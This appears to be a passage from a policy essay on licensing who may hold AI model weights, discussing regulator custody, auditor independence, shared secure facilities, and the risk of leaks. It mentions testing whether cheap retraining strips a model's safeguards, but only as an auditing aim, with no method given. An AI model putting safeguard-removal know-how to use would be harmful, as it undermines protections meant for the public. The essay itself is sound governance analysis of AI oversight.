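The purpose clause requires an applicant for an unreleased model to show that she needs it. She must do this before she has the file, unlike someone who copies an abuse image to investigate a crime. Researchers don't have to show that they need a released model, because a copy is already easy to get and supervised access to it may not exist.

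The publication clause is a response to the redactions at Anthropic. The company may well have been right that the evidence would help its competitors, but nobody outside could overrule it. A regulator could review the redactions and restore anything that was merely embarrassing. It would need technical staff who could tell embarrassing material from commercially sensitive material, and companies would probably offer those people much higher salaries.

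A second team could use the regulator's sealed copy to check a disputed result years later. But a collection of these copies would contain every model the government considered too dangerous for the public to hold, so it would attract highly capable thieves. The regulator could reduce the danger by keeping only models that licensed auditors had examined and storing them on machines with no outside connection.

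### Four people who want to keep the weights

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would easily qualify for a licence because it has security staff, no shares in AI companies and an obvious purpose. The draft still requires it to apply, because a statute that exempted the institute by name would let it keep any model for any reason, and other parts of government might want a dangerous model for their own operations. With a licence, the institute could test how well a model finds weaknesses in computer systems but could not pass the model to an intelligence agency for use in an attack.

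A non-profit with 12 employees would find it harder than a large auditor to keep model weights secure. Suppose it wants to test whether a few hundred dollars of retraining would remove the safeguards from an unreleased model, and the developer has refused to share the weights. The regulator could order it to, but the non-profit might not be able to afford isolated machines and round-the-clock monitoring. It would do better to send two people to a shared facility. The state should fund the facility from fees on developers, because otherwise only rich auditors could use their licences.

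The rule against financial interests would need careful drafting. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. An auditor with that much invested in the relationship might hesitate to publish a damaging report. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, which turned down the offer. A sensible rule would exclude auditors that depend on the developer's business but allow the developer to cover computing costs, as OpenAI does for Transluce.

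An independent researcher, such as a programmer who studies released models at home in the evenings, would send the regulator a notice describing her project and the computer she will use. She could start a month later if she heard nothing. The regulator could object if, for example, she had a conviction for hacking, and she could then appeal. If she skipped the notice, she would commit the offence even if her research were excellent. That is strict, but filing a short form is a much smaller burden than waiting a year for a drug registration. To study an unreleased model, she would have to persuade the regulator and then work in the shared facility.

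A man may have downloaded a model two years before the ban and not thought about it since. Punishing him for possessing it after the ban began would not make the law retrospective, because the offence would be keeping the file, not downloading it. He has 90 days to delete it. If he deletes the copy on his laptop but forgets one on a backup drive, he should have a defence that he did not know he still had it. Prosecutors would have trouble disproving that, and a jury should probably believe him.

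Britain gave handgun owners a similar choice after it banned most handguns in 1997, and they surrendered about 162,000. The police could check the surrendered guns against owners' firearm certificates. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who has downloaded an AI model, so the 90 days would mainly help people who wanted to obey the law. Banning a popular released model could also make criminals of many people who never heard about the deadline, which is a good reason to list released models rarely.

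### Who should choose the examiners?

The main objection to licences is that they let powerful bodies choose who examines them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and doubts that they would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. His argument does not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR did tell readers about the missing evidence. But he is right that an examiner who can lose access at any time has less power than a bank supervisor.

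A government licence would fix that problem, but it would let the government block audits that could embarrass it. The government may be a customer of the company whose model an auditor wants to test, or may have told the public that the model is safe. It could refuse an applicant on security grounds without explaining the risk. A broad defence for good-faith research avoids this because nobody needs permission, and a jury decides whether the research was genuine.

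Under a broad defence, a jury decides too late to prevent a leak. If someone claims to be a researcher and publishes a dangerous model online, convicting him does not undo the release. The risk also grows with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking an unreleased model in a given year, and leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five holders and about 87% with 200. If the 200 worked in three shared facilities, each with the same 1% risk, it would be about 3%. The real figures could be very different, and a busy facility might be riskier than a quiet office, but the number of places that hold a copy still matters.

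That argument applies only while the weights are secret. Once a developer has released a model, people worldwide have copies, and a researcher's copy adds almost nothing to the risk of a leak. The researcher might still misuse the model herself, but a criminal could download it from a foreign website without pretending to do research. Independence should therefore count for more, and security for less, once a model has been released. For this reason, the draft requires a licence to hold unreleased models but only a notice to hold released ones.

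Under this arrangement, an independent critic whom both the developer and the government distrust could study released models but might never see an unreleased one. The tribunal would help her only if it could examine the secret evidence against her, perhaps with a security-cleared lawyer acting for her. The regulator should also publish how many applications it refuses, how long each decision takes and how many people withdraw, because the refusal count would omit a researcher who gives up after waiting a year.
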